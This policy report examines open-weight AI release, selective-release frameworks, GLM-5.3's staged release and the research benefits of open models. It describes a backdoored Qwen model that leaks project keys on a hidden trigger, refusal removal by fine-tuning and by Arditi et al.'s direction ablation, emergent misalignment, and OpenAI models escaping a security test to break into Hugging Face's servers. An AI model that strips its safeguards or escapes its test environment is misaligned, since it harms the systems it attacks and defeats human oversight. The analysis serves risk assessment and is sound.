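Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. In their guidance for businesses, however, they acknowledge that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise companies to supply their own controls and to check that a downloaded file matches the original. This is sensible advice for honest companies, which may themselves be attacked through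 altered models. The security firm ProjectDiscovery, for example, altered a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models so that it handed over a software project's passwords and keys when it saw a hidden trigger. But guidance cannot make criminals install filters on the models they use.

The developer's oversight extends to honest users too, and many of them download models precisely to avoid it.

### Where the comparison with software weakens

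Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter argue that public scrutiny can make open models safer, as it did for open-source software. Seger and colleagues examine this comparison using questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about whether publishing a piece of knowledge gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to those who want to prevent misuse.

| Question | Ordinary software | Highly capable models |
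|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the weakness anyway? | Often, so publication tells them little | Less often, so publication tells them more |
| Can many people help to find a remedy? | Yes, volunteers can read and repair the code | Fewer can, because the research is slow and expensive |
| Does the remedy work? | It usually removes the flaw completely | It is often partial, because nobody fully understands the model |
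| Does the remedy reach users? | Automatic updates deliver it | Nobody can ensure that users adopt it |

Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how well attackers and defenders can understand and apply what they read, which depends on the publication and its readers. From these factors, Seger and colleagues conclude that openness favours attackers more with AI than with software. They call this tentative because the balance varies by model and new defences could change it.

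The contrast in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Seger and colleagues themselves report that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install updates. Software has the same problem as models, though software users at least have a good reason to want the update.

The table leaves out a larger difference. Volunteers who repair an open-source web server protect the thing that attackers want to break into. But when an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, repairing the model would not protect the hospital, and the model may have no flaw to repair. Public scrutiny of the weights helps with the model's own faults, such as bias or a hidden trigger. To protect the hospital, defenders have to use AI to find and close the holes in its network before attackers find them. The industry letter also makes this argument, but it depends on whether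 defenders make better use of AI than attackers do, and the history of open-source software provides little evidence about that.

### Other ways to reach the same goals

Seger and colleagues consider three things people want from openness and ask how much of each a developer could provide without publishing the weights.

Outside checks are the easiest benefit of open release to replace. A developer can give auditors and expert testers access to the model, or pay members of the public who report faults. OpenAI offered such rewards for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. Some research requires changing the model or looking inside it. For this, the developer could build a special research service or let approved people download the weights, although downloaded weights can leak. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model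 were on the public internet a week after Meta gave selected researchers access.

Openness also speeds up progress, especially for people who adapt a model to new uses, since they can experiment freely and test the finished product. It helps less with research on the most powerful systems, which only a few organisations can afford. Seger and colleagues suggest that outsiders could build add-ons for a hosted model and submit them for review, and that companies could set aside some of their profits for safety research.

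Seger and colleagues distinguish between distributing influence over AI's development, its use, its profits and its governance. Publishing weights helps most with development, because more people can take part, and least with giving the public a say in governance. It can also strengthen the original developer, which can copy the best outside improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. To distribute power, Seger and colleagues propose citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards, taxes and regulation. They also note that people can benefit from a system without having a copy of it. For example, a laboratory could run a risky drug-discovery model under tight control and share the medicines.

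Seger and colleagues admit that these measures do not replace everything openness offers. Many of the measures also depend on the company that openness is supposed to keep in check, because it would choose its own auditors and decide which researchers get access. They recognise this danger and propose that an independent body decide on access. But none of their proposals gives a business a model that keeps working after the supplier raises its price or shuts down, as a downloaded copy would. When a model is dangerous enough to withhold, its would-be users lose that benefit.

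### Amodei's position in July 2026

In his reply to the industry letter, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei agreed with more of the letter than the public quarrel suggested. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban, which Amodei denied. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

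He opposed the ban because it would not address either of the dangers that worry him most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. It makes no difference whether such a government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it keeps secret. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here because the developer loses control of them, but a ban on use by law-abiding American companies would not stop a terrorist.

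He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. He proposed three measures instead of a ban.

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei expects this to keep China from building more powerful models than America's.
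- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The blogger had already doubted that chip controls would do as much as Amodei hopes, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American models in 2025 using far fewer chips.

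The proposal for tests matters most for open release, and its effect depends largely on how testers carry them out. If they examine a model as the developer delivers it, an open model that refuses harmful requests may pass, although its users can remove the refusals. If they fine-tune it first, as Seger and colleagues recommend, they measure what it can do without the refusals. A powerful open model might then fail while an equally powerful hosted one passes, because the hosted model's developer can keep its filters running. The same tests could therefore block more open models than closed ones, even without a ban on open weights. Amodei does not say in his three proposals what should happen to a model that fails. He accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

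### Closed models fail too

Eiras and colleagues had already objected that users break the safeguards of closed models and that thieves or careless customers can leak the weights. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic now likewise warns investors in its prospectus that people may get around its filters and monitoring, and that its ability to verify customers varies with how they access the model.

Despite these failures, publishing the weights is still less safe than withholding them. A thief who steals the weights gets everything a release would have provided, but usually shares them with fewer people than a release would reach. Large models may also be harder to steal than Seger and colleagues expected in 2023, when they predicted frequent leaks partly because most weight files were smaller than 256 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are more than five times that size, even when compressed.

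Defenders also cannot always rely on closed models. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, the provider's guardrails blocked it, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Indian Express. This is a strong example for the signatories. Providers could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted service, but defenders would still have to be verified before an attack began.

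The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer, so the case also shows a danger that does not come from published weights. danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the most urgent threat is AI that builds ever more powerful AI, and that only the leading companies have the computing power for this. He wants governments to stop development at the frontier, which would not require a ban on open weights. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have similar fears about their employers' unreleased models and doubt that the public should get them in any form. These warnings are a good reason to regulate closed developers, but they do not make it safer to publish a model that can help an attacker. If governments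 halted the leading companies, open-weight developers could still catch up to them and would then face the same decision about release.

### Who gains from restrictions

Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it alone can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. Seger and colleagues, none of whom list an AI developer as an affiliation, also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

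Anthropic has a financial motive to oppose the open release of the most capable models. Substantially all of its revenue comes from its AI tools, and it warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to TechCentral.ie. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship. At Vercel, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a trust that has no financial stake and can elect most of the directors. These arrangements may weaken the financial motive, but the company still has to sell its models.

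However, the motive does not determine a company's position. OpenAI and Google depend on the same business model, but they signed the letter and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), left Anthropic to defend it alone. Amodei also rejected a ban, the measure that would have protected his company most directly, and said openly that it would shield American AI companies from competition. His other proposals conflict less with Anthropic's commercial interests. Limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese developers who undercut its prices, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one, though the exemption for weaker models would spare many small developers.

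The charge of self-interest is therefore a good reason not to let Anthropic, or any other developer, write the tests or judge the results. But it does not affect whether an attacker can remove a filter or whether a developer can recall a file, and outsiders can check both for themselves.

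## Selective release by risk level, stage and user

Selective openness is the view that a developer should choose which parts of a model to release, to whom and when, based on the harm the model could do. Seger and colleagues proposed selective release measures as alternatives to publishing the weights of the most capable models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, have since argued for selective openness as a distinct position. Both groups expect most models to stay open, but want developers to run extra checks before publishing one near the frontier.

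### Solaiman's gradient

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face arranged the release options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Most of these correspond to levels on Bengio and colleagues' scale, which has no gradual or staged level.

Solaiman describes the choice as a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. A company that keeps its model closed can prevent much misuse, but it also decides alone what the model is for and who may check it.

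The word "gradient" is slightly misleading because it suggests an even slope. A developer can return from hosted access to fully closed by switching off a server, but once a model is downloadable, the developer cannot return it to a more restricted level. Staged release also differs from the other levels because it describes a process over time, during which a model may pass through several of them.

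### Four ways to release less than everything

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. A developer can also stage a release by audience, starting with a few security firms, then adding paying customers and finally the public. At each step, the developer learns how people use the model and defenders get time to prepare, and everyone still gets the weights in the end. But if an early tester leaks the weights, anyone can get them before the developer has finished its checks.

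Under structured access, approved people use the model on agreed conditions while the weights stay with the developer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, isolated computing environments where researchers can experiment with a model but cannot copy its weights. Approving the wrong user does limited damage because the developer can close the account, and the failure becomes permanent only if somebody steals the weights. However, users lose the independence of having their own copy, and small security teams may never get approval.

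Gated download gives approved people the weights themselves, so they can use the model as freely as they could after an ordinary download. A user's demonstration on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, has the usual steps, in which an applicant logs in, reads the conditions and waits for a manual review. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which hold genetic and health data and share them only with trusted researchers who meet security standards.

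Gated access, however, controls only the first download. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week, which showed how little protection this can give. The comparison with medical data is also imperfect, because few strangers have a use for somebody's health records, but almost anyone might want a leading AI model. Developers can mark the weights to trace a leaked copy to its source, which may deter some people from leaking them. Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat such marks, and that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

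Component-by-component release lets a developer decide separately whether to publish the weights, data, code and tests. A developer might publish its safety tests and a filter for harmful requests but hold back the weights. Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing everything gives attackers more to work with. But the weights are enough for most misuse, so a developer who publishes them and withholds the data may hinder auditors more than attackers.

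Some researchers are trying to train models so that selected abilities are confined to separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the public version. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale. If it works for large models, a leak of the public version would not expose the omitted modules, although attackers could still try to supply the missing knowledge by giving the model documents or training it further.

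### Openness in proportion to safety

In a report dated July 2025 and added to a research archive in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argue that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter put it on whoever wants a restriction.

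Under this proposal, access depends on the assessment result. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, verified researchers could download it and others could work with it in a sandbox. Some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access, which would leave most of the world without them. The limits would probably change over time, since better ways to trace copies could make it safer to release stronger models.

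They want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and tests. One method they recommend is the safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. Specialists in fields such as chemistry and biology would help write the threat scenarios. This follows the example of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether new chemistry affects the Chemical Weapons Convention.

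Two reports on biological weapons show why the scenarios matter. The US National Academies examined specialised design tools and found that they could not independently produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The RAND Corporation examined general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both agreed that AI could not yet automate the whole process, but their reports differed greatly in urgency. An institute that relied on only one of them might set its threshold too high or too low.

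Özcan and colleagues do not think licences can enforce selective release. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Verified access and sandboxes are harder to evade, but someone has to build and maintain them, and the authors expect developers who believe in openness to pay for this. They also suggest that those developers could help people use existing open models well instead of always releasing a more powerful one.

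### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues published a more detailed procedure in November 2026. Five of them work at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and three at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.ai therefore helped write rules for its own products. It has a practical understanding of open release and an interest in the outcome.

The framework covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. It adapts a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That earlier framework often assumes that a developer can verify its customers, filter requests and withdraw a model. The new one keeps its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early signs that a developer needs stronger precautions). The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation, loss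 of control and other dangers.

To decide how much safety margin an open-weight model needs, assessors consider four dimensions.

- Deployment environment is where and under what conditions people run the model, including the rules and oversight that apply there.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from a criminal to a faulty installation or a misaligned model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The abilities that matter most are those an attacker could not do without.
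- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The environment, the threat sources and the capability together determine how exposed a society is. A model crosses the threshold when this exposure exceeds the society's resilience. Assessors make one overall judgement instead of setting a pass mark for each dimension, so the same model can be too dangerous now but acceptable once defences improve.

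Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a publicly downloadable model becomes available to every society at once. Banks in one country may have fixed the flaws a model can find while hospitals in another have not. Assessors who consider only the developer's own country will underestimate the danger elsewhere, but if they wait for the least prepared country, they may never approve a strong model.

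### Why the thresholds are lower for open weights

The framework sorts possible users into four groups. Ordinary users run whatever tools they can find. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one powerful computer, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. A provider can exclude some of these users from a hosted service but not from a public download.

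The groups also help one another. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's refusals, but only needs to find a version where a professional team has already done so. Assessors therefore cannot assume that a safeguard will stop most people just because they lack the skill to break it.

Like Seger and colleagues, Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to evaluate an open model after tampering, measuring the most capability that a well-resourced actor could get out of its weights. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level L, and removing its safeguards raises its measured capability by u. The untouched model must then score below L − u. This is why Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for the model "as released", though they give no values for L or u.

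Assessors could easily count the same danger twice. If they fine-tune the model before testing it, the score already includes u, so they should not also lower the threshold to account for it. They may still want a lower threshold because the developer cannot see attacks or close accounts, but they would have to justify that reduction separately.

Tse and colleagues also ask developers to give auditors full access to the weights and to compare the model with what people can already obtain. A model more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below that level could be given a simplified evaluation. When the developer changes the training data, the tools or the form of release, it should retest the affected parts.

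### Green, yellow and red zones

The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights and documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts or stages the release, or offers an API while it evaluates the weights |
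| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The rules for open-weight and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can deploy a moderately risky model by taking precautions, but these do not carry over to downloaded copies. For an open-weight developer, the yellow zone therefore largely means that it should not publish the weights yet. The model can move to green if its built-in safeguards prove durable or if society becomes better prepared. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosting sites, companies and public authorities can still limit the harm.

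Tse and colleagues omit loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human control, from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission has limited effect because the red lines they adopt still cover loss of control. They also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, since that reasoning might contain a harmful plan even when the model's visible answers are harmless.

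The break-in at Hugging Face by a closed developer's models supports this caution. But if control fails, open release could matter a great deal, because nobody could shut down every copy of an open model.

### One model in all three zones

Suppose that testers ask a new model to carry out 100 simulated break-ins at hospitals and power companies. The developer has decided in advance that completing more than 30 puts a model in the yellow zone and completing more than 70 crosses a red line. These numbers are invented because the framework leaves such limits to the assessors.

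As delivered, the model refuses nearly every request and completes 5 break-ins. This might be good enough if the developer kept the model on its own servers, with filters and monitoring. To assess an open release, the testers fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and it then completes 45 break-ins. The model needs several expensive computers, which excludes most ordinary users at first, but hosting companies could soon rent it out cheaply. The developer places the model in the yellow zone.

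It then gives 50 security teams API access to the model for ten weeks, and they use it to find and repair flaws in common hospital software. When the testers run the altered model against the repaired systems, it completes 25 break-ins, so the developer moves the model to green and publishes the weights. The weights are unchanged, but releasing them is safer than it was ten weeks earlier because the hospital software has been repaired.

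A different test could reverse this decision. If the testers add a wrapper that lets the model retry failed steps and divide the work among several copies, the model might complete 75 break-ins and land in the red zone. The testers might also find that half of the hospitals have not installed the repairs, which would mean the score of 25 applies only to the other half. The zones give the developer a clear procedure once the results are in, but the developer still has to choose a test that resembles a real attack.

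### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, three months before the framework appeared. It built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and trained it further, partly on finding software flaws. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the company says it was surprised by how quickly the model progressed from spotting single flaws to planning complete attacks. Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

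| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find and confirm flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turn real flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The scores are Z.ai's own, and nobody had independently verified them when it announced the model, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. They indicate that GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Z.ai released the model in the following steps.

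- On 14 August, it announced GLM-5.3 to the public, gave access to selected partners and held back the weights for about two weeks. It promised to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.
- By 18 August, all subscribers to its coding service could use the hosted model.
- In the last week of August, it published the weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August.

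The partners were to examine the model in controlled environments. In Reuters' coverage, Z.ai said less about their tests than about its own precautions. It said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. The company also had security teams in China run its models on real software. After expert review, they counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them decades old. Z.ai keeps a public record of these flaws, including those it has not yet fully disclosed.

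Neither the documentation nor the model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes safety test results. They also do not describe what the partners tried, what the company changed in response or what finding would have stopped the release. The search for flaws showed that the model is useful to defenders, and therefore to attackers, but it did not test whether the model's refusals persist after fine-tuning.

Request screening and monitoring also stay on Z.ai's servers when somebody downloads the model. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* lists the weights as ungated, so anyone can download them without approval. The model card repeats the high cybersecurity scores and does not mention a weaker public version. Unless Z.ai removed abilities without saying so, anyone with the weights can try to recover the functions it promised to reserve for verified users. The company acknowledged on 14 August that it could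 not control what people do with the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Under one lasting restriction in the licence, companies with revenue above 10 billion dollars must pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model, according to the combined accounts of noze and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review may improve security at a few major hosting companies, but it does not affect a criminal who runs a private copy. By 6 September, the model card showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

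Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, writing that Z.ai published the weights "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Their source is the company's announcement of 14 August, which came before the release and so shows only what the company planned. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. The delay is a real change in practice, but a flaw that has gone unnoticed for decades can take longer than two weeks to repair everywhere, and anyone with the weights can now look for the flaws that remain.

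### Vague thresholds, self-assessment and competitors

Critics can fairly object that the thresholds are vague. Nobody has a common unit for judging when "exposure exceeds resilience," so two careful developers could test the same model and place it in different zones. A single fixed score would also have problems, since tests become outdated and developers can train models to pass them. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by publishing its tests, and the results that would stop a release, before it knows how the model performs. Outsiders could then argue about the limits before they were final, and the developer would find it harder to move them afterwards.

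Self-assessment is a more serious weakness because the company that decides whether a model is safe also gains customers and prestige by releasing it. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety work but relied on an internal standard with no external oversight. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for the most capable releases, but their framework is voluntary, so a developer can still publish without an audit.

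Government testers can provide an independent check if they get access early enough. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, more than three weeks after its public release on 16 June and too late to influence that decision. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open release as still to come. A hosted stage can therefore give outsiders time to examine a model before its weights are released, which can't be undone. However, they also need to be able to change the weights to test the model as an attacker would use it.

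Even an honest and well-tested decision to restrict a model may achieve little if a competitor publishes an equivalent one. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. They acknowledge that these tests do not measure weapons risk. But the case shows how one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another publishes a similarly capable one with few constraints.

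Good intentions are not enough to prevent a dangerous release, because any one developer can misjudge the risk. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them, because once it has published, the next release adds less to what attackers can already obtain and the others can justify publishing too. Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in what attackers can obtain can add up to a large one, and ask developers to review the total from time to time.

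Özcan and colleagues want enforceable standards and cooperation between different countries' safety institutes, so that cautious developers don't lose their users to careless ones. Until such standards exist, a lone developer that delays release can give defenders a head start only until a competitor publishes an equivalent, so waiting is most useful when the developer is well ahead of everyone else.

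## What open models have given research, industry and competition

A developer that delays a model's release, or limits it to approved users, also delays or reduces its benefits to everyone else. Eiras and colleagues supported their list of benefits mainly with examples. The evidence now also includes accounts that three American companies gave to Congress and a study of a large online community of users. People clearly get a great deal of use from open models, but it is harder to tell how much they would lose if access were restricted.

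### Looking inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, change them, and see how the answer changes, while users of a chat assistant see only the answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) did this with 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They then subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To find out whether this direction causes refusals, they removed it from each activation x while the model was running:

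x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ measures how much of x lies along it. With the direction removed, the models answered most of the harmful requests. When the researchers added r instead, the models refused harmless requests too.

This finding is dual-use. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites it both as an example of how open models help researchers find weak safeguards and as evidence that users can stop a model from refusing any request.

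This experiment required researchers to record and change activations, which a sandbox could allow but an ordinary API does not. The developer would have to approve an experiment that switches off its model's refusals, and some might be reluctant.

Findings from small models may not hold for large ones, so researchers also want access to strong models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

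### A training method that crossed between open and closed developers

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open models, and open research often draws on improvements in closed systems. Direct preference optimisation is an example of this exchange.

- In March 2022, OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the main model learned by trial and error to produce answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI published the method but kept the weights.
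- In April 2022, Anthropic published a large set of people's choices between a chat assistant's answers.
- In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers could do without the second model. They tested the idea on small open models, including a version of Pythia that they trained on Anthropic's data.
- In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face used the method to turn a small open-weight model from Mistral into a chat assistant, Zephyr. It learned from preferences that GPT-4, a closed model, had supplied.
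- In December 2024, OpenAI began offering the method to customers who fine-tune its closed models.

For a question x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the method adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β determines how strongly the training discourages large departures from the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1.

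To do this, researchers need the probability a model assigns to whole answers and the ability to change its weights. The Pythia model they used had only 2.8 billion parameters, so a rule that restricted only the most capable models would not have prevented the work. The researchers also relied on a method and a dataset that closed developers had chosen to publish, which supports the view of Casper and colleagues that openness about methods and evaluations matters as well as openness about weights.

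### A discovery made through a closed developer's service

Some research on a model's weights can begin even if the weights aren't public. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The paper also reports a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model.

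Other researchers then looked for the cause. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters and published the altered models for others to examine. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o's internal activations and found patterns they associated with a "misaligned persona". A little more training on good examples largely reversed the effect.

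The discovery therefore depended on a hosted service that accepted flawed code as training data. A stricter service might have blocked it. Searching for a cause required access to a model's internals, and outsiders could check OpenAI's explanation only in other models.

### What the weights cannot provide

Weights are enough for these studies of a finished model's behaviour. Questions about how the model came to behave that way often require more.

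| Purpose | What people need |
|---|---|
| Run a fixed version privately | Weights and inference code |
| Adapt a model to a language or business | Weights and their own examples |
| Find the internal cause of a refusal | Weights |
| Check whether a model learned from a certain book or test | Training data |
| Find out when an ability appeared in training | Weights from intermediate stages |
| Test how removing some data changes a model | Training data, training code and a lot of computing power |

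The last row matters for safety because some researchers hope to prevent dangerous abilities by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues report conflicting results. They say developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering, which makes the results hard to compare. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal this information.

The trend is towards releasing less of each model. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that in 2025, models with only open weights overtook fully open-source ones for the first time.

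### Why people run their own models

Most users may not miss the training data. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. One member called a language model's source "economically useless" because few people could afford to train the model again. Others insisted that a model isn't open source unless people can rebuild it.

The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 topics and read the most discussed posts. They give the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher coded the whole sample, and the team discussed the results.

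One member used open models because unannounced changes to an API had disrupted their work, and another used a local model in therapy to keep patients' information private. Some wanted models that wouldn't refuse to write horror stories or erotic role-play. Members saw little danger in letting anyone alter a model, because they thought bad actors would exist anyway.

Running a model at home is not always cheaper. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost 20 dollars in electricity, compared with 400 dollars through the cheapest API. That comparison leaves out the price of the computer, and a 2,000-dollar computer would pay for itself only after about 42 billion tokens. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to match the cost of OpenAI's models. Members also complained that open models were difficult to install and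 often worse in languages other than English.

Community members solved many problems by improving each other's unfinished work. One member published a model, WizardVicunaLM, and a new way to train it but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared compressed copies. When someone tested how compression affected a model's quality, other members added their own measurements. After software updates repeatedly made older model files unusable, members backed a new common file format, GGUF.

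This kind of cooperation would be hard to preserve under structured access, because every volunteer would need approval and nobody could pass an altered model to a stranger. But the members were enthusiasts, and the sample favours popular discussions. Many of the models were also small, so proposals that restrict only the most capable models would leave much of this activity unaffected.

### Three companies that use Chinese models

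The best recent evidence on business use of open models comes from politicians who want less of it. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. We cannot tell from these three examples how common such use is.

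Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told US lawmakers that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

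Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The committees say this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. Anysphere now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" but has set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

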